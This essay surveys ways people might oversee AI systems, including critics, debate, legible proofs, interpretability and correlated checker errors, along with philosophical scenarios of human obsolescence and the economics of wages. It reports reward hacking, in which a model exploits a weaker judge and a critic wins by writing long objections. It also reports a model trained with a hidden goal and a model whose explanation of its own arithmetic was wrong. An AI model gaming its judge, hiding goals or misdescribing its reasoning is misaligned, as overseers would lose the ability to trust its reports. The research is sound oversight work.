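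Some professions keep manual skills alive. Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, including on how they handle failures of the automatic systems. In the 2000s, the US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars because satellite navigation was easier and more accurate. It brought the training back about a decade later out of concern that an enemy could disable the satellites. Restoring the training was fairly easy because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the skill and helped with the new course.

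Software companies have no comparable rules. In the skill model above, an engineer who works by hand one day in five keeps a skill of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for one who does so one day in twenty. The extra manual days would slow her work every week, and her employer would benefit from them only if the AI system failed or somebody had to judge its work without help.

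## Whether machines can help people understand and check other machines

People may never have to judge an AI system's work without help. A system that can write a million lines of code can presumably also explain them, search them for faults and answer questions about them. An engineer at the billing company could ask one AI system what another system's change does, so she wouldn't need the time to read every line or the skill to write the change herself. The prospect of such help is the best reason to doubt that people will lose oversight, and researchers have tested several forms of it.

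### Explanations and summaries

The simplest kind of help is an explanation that comes with the answer. Such an explanation improves oversight only if people find it less convincing when the answer is wrong.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared how accurately people and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among several people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

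The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the 280 sentences. People who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence relied on it too much. Those who saw only the search results and quotations it had found did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But as people improved with practice, the quotations stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help made them do worse.

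The approach was much less successful on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on expert knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% correctly, and combining its answers with people's raised this to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78%. The researchers had no such rule, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

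They also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they accepted correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Splitting a question into smaller ones helped people with long documents but did not help them spot deception, perhaps because the smaller questions were about a conversation's topic rather than the AI's honesty. The participants were members of the public, and experts might do better.

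Checking an explanation against other sources doesn't necessarily help. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read long answers by GPT-4 and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong.

### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in an output instead of explaining why it is right. A person can often check a specific criticism quickly. For example, if the criticism is that a billing change taxes refunded items twice, an engineer can enter one refund and check the total.

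OpenAI trained language models to critique computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reported that these critics caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but also invented some. People who worked with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

More recent AI critics can find faults in scientific papers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Of the criticisms by a reviewer based on GPT-5.2, 60.0% met all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

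This comparison may favor the AI reviewers, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made nearly nine on average and probably included more minor ones. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer. They often misunderstood the customs of a subfield or lost track of material spread over several files. Still, about a quarter of their criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned, so an editor would learn something by using one.

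A critic is most useful when it finds a fault. If it finds none, the engineer has to know how many faults it usually misses, and she can't learn that from its report.

### Debate before a judge

Debate is meant to help a person judge AI systems that know more than she does. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. If one system wrongly claims that a change to billing software handles refunds correctly, its opponent can point to the faulty line of code, and the judge has to check only that line.

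The latest experiment with human judges gives some support to the idea that machines can help people check other machines. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

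The result is weaker than it looks. The judges ended only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. They started below 50%, partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the subject, so judges who guessed again would also have improved. The percentages imply fewer than 100 judges in each group, so the nine-point gap between the groups at the end could be due to chance. However, a 2025 study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar effect. Debate improved judgements of disputed factual claims by 6.9%, while advice from one side did not help overall.

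If people are too slow to judge every debate, a weaker AI system could do it. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped GPT-5.2 as a judge but not most of the other models they tried. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible reason. They had one model solve coding and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so most of the benefit came from one good criticism.

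Debate may matter more for training models than for judging single answers. A model that trains on a judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as its judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while the model's answers got worse. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when the researchers added a critic that was rewarded for convincing it that the answer was wrong. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers.

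In early trials without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A 150-word limit solved this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues noticed the problem because they could compare the judge's decisions with known answers. Nobody could make that comparison when the answer is unknown, which is when people would need debate most.

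### Training models to be easy to follow

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Anil and colleagues proposed a training game for this in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) and tried it on simple yes-or-no problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game to language models that solve school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover had to write more clearly to convince it.

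The method also made solutions easier for people to check, though nobody had trained the model on their judgements. Kirchner and colleagues gave paid checkers 45 seconds per solution. Solutions from a model trained only to get correct answers became harder and slower to check, while those from the helpful prover became easier to check over the rounds. The method failed when the verifier was the same size as the prover or extremely small compared with it, so it may stop working if the gap between a model and its human readers becomes too large.

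The clear model was also less accurate, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax". It solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved about 80%, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kim and Lee divided the work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. They used small models and easy problems, and they didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

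A translated solution is a new argument for the solver's answer and may not show how the solver reached that answer. Similarly, the Navier–Stokes manuscript and its Lean code contained different arguments. How the solver reached its answer hardly matters to someone who only wants to check the answer, but an engineer who wants to predict where the solver will fail next needs to know how it works.

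### Reading a model's internal representations

Interpretability tools examine the numbers inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. A language model turns each word or part of a word it reads into long lists of numbers, called internal representations. Researchers can train a "probe", a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict something about the model, such as whether it treats a statement as true. Other tools break the numbers down into millions of "features", each of which becomes active when the text concerns a particular subject, such as a famous bridge.

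Tools that trace a model's internal computation can show that the model's explanation of itself is wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described carrying the 1. The researchers got a satisfying account of the model's computation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out much of it.

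There is also some evidence that access to a model's internals helps with oversight. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and its training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the result doesn't show how much access to the internals helped.

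A person still has to interpret what these tools find. There are far too many features to label by hand, so researchers usually have another language model label them, and then they have to trust the labels.

### Who checks the checker?

All these methods put another machine between the person and the output. If the engineer cannot judge the billing change, she may not be able to judge the critic's report on it either. She could use a third system to check the critic, but then she would have to decide whether to trust that system.

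People can sometimes escape the regress of machines checking machines when a claim is easier to check than to discover. A reviewer might never find a mistake in how software handles refunds, but can confirm it in a minute once a machine critic points it out. Formal verification works similarly, since people can inspect the small program that checks the proofs. Neither method helps much in judging whether a design is wise or a report is misleading, because no single test can settle those questions.

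The engineer can also test the checker. If she plants 100 faults and it finds 90, she learns something about its reliability without knowing how it works. But people can plant only faults they can think of. A checker may find 90% of those but far fewer of the faults that a very capable system would make, by accident or on purpose.

A laboratory might have each generation of models check a slightly more capable one, with people checking only the weakest. Elasky and colleagues cite a study by Engels and others of four oversight games, in which the weaker side succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger. Small steps between generations would therefore make each check easier, but they would also require more checks, any of which could fail.

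Using several checkers helps only if they miss different faults. Suppose that two checkers each miss a share *p* of all faults, and that the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The share that both miss is

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If each misses 10%, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Out of 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
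| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 79 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches only 45 of the 100 faults that the first one missed, instead of the 90 it would catch if the two were independent. Adding more checkers may not help much. Suppose the correlation arises because all the checkers behave identically on half of the faults and independently on the rest. Ten checkers would then miss 5% of the faults, whereas ten independent ones would miss one in ten billion.

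Nobody has measured this correlation for AI systems that check complex work, but related measurements are discouraging. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting errors differ from missed faults, so the table's row for 0.77 is only an illustration. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Using a different type of system may not solve the problem, since in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident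 errors of a cheaper kind of AI judge.

The AI reviewers of scientific papers also resembled one another. Pairs of them raised the same issues 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Editors often choose human reviewers for their different expertise, which may explain part of this gap.

Mixing models can still help. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven AI judges discussed a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often. A company can measure the problem directly by planting faults and counting those that all its checkers miss. It should pay more attention to that count than to how well each checker does alone.

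### Trusting experts one cannot check

People often rely on experts they cannot check, so the regress may seem to set too high a standard. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that such reliance is often rational. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer have never seen the studies and could not evaluate them. Hardwig held that a person can still have good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. Deferring to the expert may even be more rational than thinking for herself, because her own thinking would be worse.

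Hardwig pointed out that scientists are in the same position. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or some things are known only by a community. If he is right, people can use outputs responsibly without understanding every one of them.

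But Hardwig was defending trust that rests on good reasons. When a company trusts an outside accountant, it can usually appeal to at least four, and they apply unevenly to AI systems:

- **Track record.** An AI system can have a better one than any accountant, because a company can test it on thousands of cases. The record covers only cases where somebody knew the answer, though, and an update may make it out of date overnight.
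- **Rival experts.** A second accountant may expose the first one's mistakes, and gains clients by doing so. Rival AI systems are cheap and quick to consult, but they are more likely to make the same mistakes.
- **Sanctions.** An accountant who lies can lose her licence or go to prison. A court can fine the company that sells an AI system, but nobody knows how to punish the system itself in a way that would deter it.
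- **Shared interests.** An accountant wants to keep her clients and has to live under the same laws as they do. An AI system may have no interests at all, or training may have given it goals that its developers did not intend. Its developer wants satisfied customers, which is not quite the same as wanting correct answers.

A track record is therefore the best reason to trust AI systems. It is strongest for routine work that people can check afterwards and weakest for new kinds of work, where people would most like to have other reasons for trust. Society could strengthen those other reasons, for example by making developers pay for the damage their systems cause or by requiring checkers to come from a different company.

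In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig added that trust in an expert depends partly on her character. She has to be honest, competent, and aware of the limits of her competence. Some current models have trouble with the last requirement. The model in the study by Xu and colleagues, for example, was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

### The extended-mind reply

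Some philosophers would say it is a mistake to ask what a person understands without her tools. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the same job as memory. By the same reasoning, an engineer and her AI system might together understand a program that neither would understand alone.

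Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, apply this idea to AI safety. They argue that an AI system that shapes what a person notices and how she reasons is no longer a separate thing for her to control. They think safety depends on designing the person and the system as one unit in which each limits the other. The person would set goals and judge values, and the system would find patterns and combine information. They acknowledge that a user who always has an explanation at hand may keep the illusion of understanding while losing the ability to audit the system's output. They also admit that nobody has validated their framework directly.

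Otto wrote his notebook himself and had once accepted everything in it, while an AI system presents the engineer with claims she has never considered. Clark and Chalmers thought that Otto's notebook counted as part of his mind partly because he trusted it automatically. Someone who oversees a system has to be able to doubt it, so the engineer becomes less able to check the system as it becomes more completely part of her thinking.

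A defender could answer that people also check parts of their own minds, as when someone doubts a memory because it conflicts with other things she knows. That check depends on having other knowledge to compare the memory with. An engineer can catch her AI system's mistakes about the billing system in the same way if she knows the billing system well, but not if everything she knows about it came from the AI system.

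### Telling real from apparent understanding

In "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Drawing on earlier psychology, they describe how people can think they understand something in more depth than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips and toilets, and people lowered their ratings after trying to explain how these things work. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that people who had just looked up explanations online thought they could explain unrelated subjects better, as if the internet's knowledge were their own.

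Messeri and Crockett's article is an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how common such illusions are among scientists who use AI. But chatbots are well suited to producing them, because they explain almost anything fluently and people seldom have to test whether they could have explained it themselves.

An experiment could test whether an explanation gives people understanding or only the feeling of it. Some of the company's engineers would get a correct explanation of the billing change, others an equally fluent one that is wrong about refunds, and the rest none. All would rate their own understanding. Then, without AI, they would predict what the program charges on 20 new invoices, some unusual, and say what would break if a tax rule changed. If the correct explanation gave real understanding, the engineers who got it would predict better than those who got none. If both explanations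 raised the ratings equally but neither improved the predictions, the explanations would have produced only the feeling of understanding. In the study that taught AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters, the players similarly had to find moves in positions they had not seen before.

This test would not fairly assess the extended-mind reply, which is about what people can do with their tools. Researchers would instead let the engineers keep their AI system but make it give wrong explanations in some cases. If an engineer and her system understand the program together, they should notice when an explanation conflicts with what the program does. They should also do better than the AI system alone, since otherwise the engineer contributes nothing. On the hardest questions used by Xu and colleagues, people who saw the model's suggestions were right 38.3% of the time, and the model alone was right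 37.7%.

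## Scenarios in which humans become obsolete

A person who adds less than one percentage point to a machine's accuracy, as people did on those hardest questions, is expensive to keep. An employer might reasonably let the machine answer alone. For more than 160 years, writers have imagined something like this happening to everybody, but they have had quite different outcomes in mind:

- **obsolescence**, when nobody needs people's work or thought any more;
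- **enfeeblement**, when people can no longer do things for themselves;
- **marginalisation**, when people no longer decide what happens;
- **replacement**, when people no longer exist and something else has taken their place.

People can lose their economic role, their power and their skills separately. Many eighteenth-century English landowners lived on rents and did no work that anyone needed, yet they ran Parliament. Enslaved workers on American cotton plantations were skilled, and the plantations could not operate without them, but they had no say in how the plantations or the country were run. The operators of the automated plants that Bainbridge described had lost much of their skill but still had to take over in emergencies.

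### Butler's domesticated humans

In 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the title *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by human use as animals are shaped by natural selection. He assumed that machines improve far faster than animals, that people keep giving them more power to regulate themselves, and that people's own interests will keep this going. He concluded that machines would one day rule the earth, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

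Humans in Butler's future are useful to machines, as horses and dogs were to humans in 1863. They build, fuel and repair the machines, and Butler expected the machines to treat them kindly for that reason. The people who repair the machines are "thoroughly acquainted with their constitutions". Butler's humans have therefore lost only their supremacy, and they still have their jobs, skills and understanding of machines.

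Butler called for the immediate destruction of every machine. If people found this impossible, that would prove their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, but Butler developed its argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed its more recent machines. The treatise that persuaded the country to do this points out that the population has grown because of steam power, so a sudden loss of steam would be like doubling the population with no extra food. It also predicts that people will accept their new position for the sake of cheaper food and clothing, and that the change will be too gradual to shock anyone. It asks whether man might become a parasite on the machines, "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid".

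Another author in the novel replies that machines are only limbs that people keep outside their bodies. This resembles Clark and Chalmers' later claim that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. The novel's author of this reply worries instead that machines will make life so easy that the human body withers.

Butler makes a good case that people can gradually become dependent on machines. His argument gives less support to the idea that machines could rule people, because a steam engine has no aims of its own, even when people depend on it too much to switch it off.

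### Forster and Wiener on understanding

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a single Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Its designers left full instructions, but each of their successors mastered only a part, and eventually nobody understood the whole Machine. When the music develops strange gasps and the bathwater begins to stink, people complain to the committee that runs the Mending Apparatus, but after a while they get used to the faults. Then their beds fail to appear, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Later the communication system fails without warning, followed by the light and the air.

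In the story, people get everything from one system, nobody understands enough of it to trace a fault from one part to another, and the means of repair are part of the same system. Under these conditions, a fault in the means of repair can be fatal. People also miss early warnings because they have learned to put up with every small fault. They distrust direct observation, and a popular lecturer urges his audience to get their ideas second-hand, "and if possible tenth-hand".

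Understanding matters more in Forster's story than in any of the other early scenarios, but losing it may not be enough to cause the disaster. Knowledge is normally divided among people, as in Hardwig's example of the physics paper with 99 authors. The literary scholar Emelie Jonsson argues that Forster's people die because they have adapted to a "narrow and unreliable niche". A second, separate Machine might have saved them even if nobody had understood either one, and so might the ability to live on the surface, where the story's outcasts survive.

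The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought people could lose control even if they could eventually understand every machine they built. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued as follows:

1. Machines can act faster than people can work out what they are doing.
2. To prevent a disaster, people have to understand what is happening before the machine has finished.
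3. People's understanding may therefore come too late to be of any use.

Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner might be bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped it at any time, but he didn't know that he should. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he doesn't feel the position of his limbs. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the owner has causal power without epistemic access.

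The owner could have protected himself by making the factory stop whenever the warehouse held a month's supply of bottles. Such a limit requires no understanding of how the machine works, but it helps only against harms that somebody has foreseen. For unforeseen harms, Wiener advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

### Good's last invention and Moravec's successors

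Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, according to a timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, gave a reason why machines might overtake people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

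Quotations of this line, including Gizmodo's, often omit Good's condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would then stay in charge by following the machine's own advice on how to control it, so they would face the problem of checking a checker in its most direct form.

Good's premises show that an ultraintelligent machine could improve on human designs, but not how quickly. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or require experiments and factories that take time no matter how clever the designer is. Vinge notes in an essay that Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Even if Good was right about the rest, his scenario is one in which human inventors are no longer needed, though they could still invent for pleasure.

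In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that people pass on ever more of their culture outside their genes, through books and machines. He expected machines to take over every essential human function, including the maintenance, reproduction and improvement of machines. Culture could then continue without people, and Moravec foresaw a world from which the human race "has been swept away by the tide of cultural change". People would lose the protection that Butler's humans had, because the machines would no longer need anyone to build or repair them.

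That last step does not follow. People could continue to exist even if machines could do without them. Moravec's argument also needs the premise that machines would deprive people of what they need to live, or that people would choose to give up their bodies. He hoped for the second. In one of his scenarios, a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time. The patient stays awake and can press a button to compare each simulated layer with the original. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book for *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) objected that Moravec took for granted that the mind is a kind of machine that other machinery can duplicate; if it isn't, the operation kills the patient.

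### Bostrom's two futures

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious, "a Disneyland without children". This could happen if competition favors the most efficient systems, those systems are not conscious, and nobody manages to restrain the competition. Firms might, for example, replace whole minds with separate modules for calculation and negotiation, none of which enjoys anything. The economy would prosper with no one left to benefit. Whether the most efficient systems would lack consciousness is the most uncertain part of this scenario, since scientists do not agree on what makes a system conscious.

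In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that machines do what people want and that everyone is rich. People then no longer need paid work, which he calls shallow redundancy. They may also lose the practical reasons for much of what they do in their free time, which he calls deep redundancy. A drug could keep them as fit as exercise does, and a robot might bring up their children better than they could. People are no longer needed in this future, but they still exist and may be very capable.

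| Work | What happens to people | Must they lose understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Butler | Marginalised, but still needed | No |
| Forster | Enfeebled, and then most die | Yes |
| Wiener | Marginalised | No, it only has to come too late |
| Good | Obsolete as inventors | No, but they need the machine's advice |
| Moravec | Replaced, perhaps by choice | No |
| Bostrom (2014) | Replaced by systems without consciousness | No |
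| Bostrom (2024) | Obsolete, but rich | No |

Only Forster's scenario requires people to lose their understanding of the machines. Teaching people to understand AI systems better would therefore do little to prevent most of these futures. It would help Wiener's factory owner only if it also made him understand sooner.

### Enfeeblement in modern writing on AI risk

Forster's idea has returned in recent work on the dangers of AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that civilisation has survived only because each generation taught the next, an effort he estimated at about a trillion person-years. If machines hold the knowledge and do the work, the practical reason for learning disappears, and a generation that has not learned cannot easily teach its children. Hendrycks and Mazeika added in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that economic pressure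 contributes, because companies hand over more work to AI as it becomes faster and cheaper than people, which leaves people with less reason to acquire skills.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI dangers, combines these ideas into a feedback loop. Each decision to let an AI system do something is sensible by itself, but together these decisions erode people's skills, their confidence, and eventually their ability to recognise bad advice, which makes them rely on AI even more. Companies and public offices automate their decisions too, so someone refused a loan by an algorithm can no longer find an official who might overrule it. Past some threshold, society has dismantled so much of what it would need to live without AI that going back is practically impossible.

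The steps of this loop have very different amounts of support.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People hand over tasks because AI is faster or better | Well documented, especially in software |
| They lose skills or never gain them | Good for learners over short periods, mixed for experienced professionals |
| They become worse at spotting AI errors | Some, from short tests of debugging |
| They then hand over more | Very little |
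| Institutions leave no person to appeal to | Mostly conjecture |
| Society cannot go back | Conjecture |

Grey and Segerie offer little evidence. They compare AI to satellite navigation, which they say has weakened people's spatial reasoning, but they cite no study. Dahmani and Bohbot's GPS study supports this claim, but it is weak evidence about whether people would lose the ability to write, analyse or plan.

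Even if every step occurred, the loop might not end in helplessness. Suppose that skill has a scale of 100 points, and that each point a person loses leads her to hand over enough extra work to lose another *g* points. An initial loss of *L* points then grows to

L + gL + g²L + … = L / (1 − g)

If *g* is 0.5, an initial loss of 10 points grows to 20 and stops there. If *g* is 0.9, the loss grows to 100, and she has no skill left. Nobody has measured *g* for any skill. It could be negative for some people, such as a driver who notices that she keeps getting lost and starts to practise without the app.

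All three works compare enfeeblement to the film *WALL-E* (2008), in which robots serve spaceship passengers who have grown too fat to walk. The captain later becomes curious about Earth and takes the ship back from its autopilot, and the passengers return to farming. The film is no better evidence than Forster's story, but it illustrates how people might dislike being helpless and do something about it. Russell thinks the remedy is mainly cultural: people would have to value their own abilities. He also thinks machines should sometimes refuse to help, as a good parent eventually refuses to tie a child's shoelaces.

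### Would anyone still pay people to work?

People could become economically obsolete without losing any of their skills. Many economists doubt that this would happen, because of comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently. The more efficient country does best to concentrate on the goods where its advantage is largest and buy other things from its neighbour. By the same reasoning, people should still have some work even if machines are better at everything.

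The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024) that if AI systems are scarce, businesses can save money by hiring people even for work that AI does faster. Suppose an AI system can do in three minutes the accounting that takes a person an hour, and can also do medical research, which the person cannot. If research companies will pay $1,000 for an hour of the system's time, three minutes cost $50. A business then saves money by hiring an accountant for less than $50 an hour and leaving the AI system to the researchers.

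The answer to Smith is that comparative advantage guarantees that people are relatively better at something, but it does not set their wage. No business will pay a person more for an hour's work than the machine time that would replace it costs. The highest possible wage *w* is therefore

w = r × h

where *r* is the price of an hour of machine time and *h* is the number of machine hours needed to replace one human hour. If companies can build as many AI systems as they like, competition will push *r* down towards the cost of building and running one.

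| | Machines scarce | Machines plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a machine hour (*r*) | $1,000 | $40 |
| Machine time that replaces one human hour (*h*) | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Highest wage for an hour of accounting | $50 | $2 |

The accountant and the AI system are each as good at accounting in the second case as in the first, and she still has a comparative advantage in it. Her wage has fallen by 96% only because machine time has become cheap. Human wages therefore depend on whether machine capacity stays scarce, at least for work that machines can do as well as people.

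AI systems are hard to keep scarce because people can manufacture more of them. If a system earns $1,000 an hour and costs $40, investors will build more until the price falls or something else runs out. People benefit if the limit is on something only machines need, such as advanced chips. But if the limit is on energy or land, which people also need, machines may outbid them. Smith accepts that his argument fails in that case.

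Recent economic models reach similar conclusions:

- In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over ever harder ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If machines eventually master every task, wages collapse. They may fall even earlier, if automation spreads faster than companies invest in new capital. Scarce inputs that nobody can make more of may deepen the fall.
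- In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a person, which corresponds to *r × h*. Labour's share of total income approaches zero.

Workers could receive a tiny share of an economy's income without being poor. If they initially receive 60%, and the economy grows a hundredfold while total wages stay the same, their share falls to 0.6% but they are no poorer. They could be better off if machines have made most goods cheaper. But if data centres had driven up the price of land, a wage of $2 an hour would not cover the rent.

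Grey and Segerie report that the economist Matthew Barnett estimates a 33% chance of wages falling below subsistence, the minimum people need to live, within 20 years, and a 67% chance within a century. They attribute these figures to economic models. A model's results hold only under its assumptions, and someone has to judge how likely those are, so the figures are better read as one informed opinion.

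Some work might escape the limit on wages because customers want a person to do it, so no amount of machine time can replace it. Chess players still earn prize money even though a phone can beat the world champion, and many patients would probably prefer a human nurse even if a robot were more skilful. It is unclear whether there would be enough such work for everyone, or whether these preferences would last once machines were much cheaper.

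Horses are a discouraging comparison for human workers. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and only about 2 million by the early 1950s, as Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence*. Horses still had a comparative advantage over tractors at some tasks, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Bostrom points out that people, unlike horses, can own capital. A person whose labour is worth $2 an hour can live well if she owns shares in the companies that own the machines, or receives a state pension paid for by taxing them. Economic obsolescence would therefore be hardest on people who have only their labour to sell and no political claim on anyone else's income.

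### Is obsolescence bad?

Some people welcome machine successors. Moravec thought of intelligent robots as humanity's children, and Leithauser reports that he once said he had "no loyalty to DNA". He held that what matters about humanity is its knowledge and thought, which could continue in machines and spread through the universe. He also thought it was too late to turn back, saying in a 1995 prediction recorded by Elon University that "most of us would starve" if people tried to reverse the development of technology. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has likewise argued that people should plan for their succession by AI rather than resist it.

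Bostrom's "Disneyland without children", a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious, is a serious problem for Moravec's view. From the outside, such a society might look exactly like a civilisation of conscious machines. Moravec expected machines to develop a consciousness comparable to that of humans, but if he was wrong, they would keep producing knowledge with nobody left to experience it. Somebody who shares his values should therefore want very strong evidence that the machines are conscious before welcoming them as heirs.

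Other critics would object even if the machines were conscious, just as parents are usually happy for their children to outlive them but not to push them out of the house. Leithauser also doubted that an immortal mind in a computer would still be human. He argued that people can appreciate *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* because they share the authors' helplessness against death, and that much of this art would mean less to a being that could not die.

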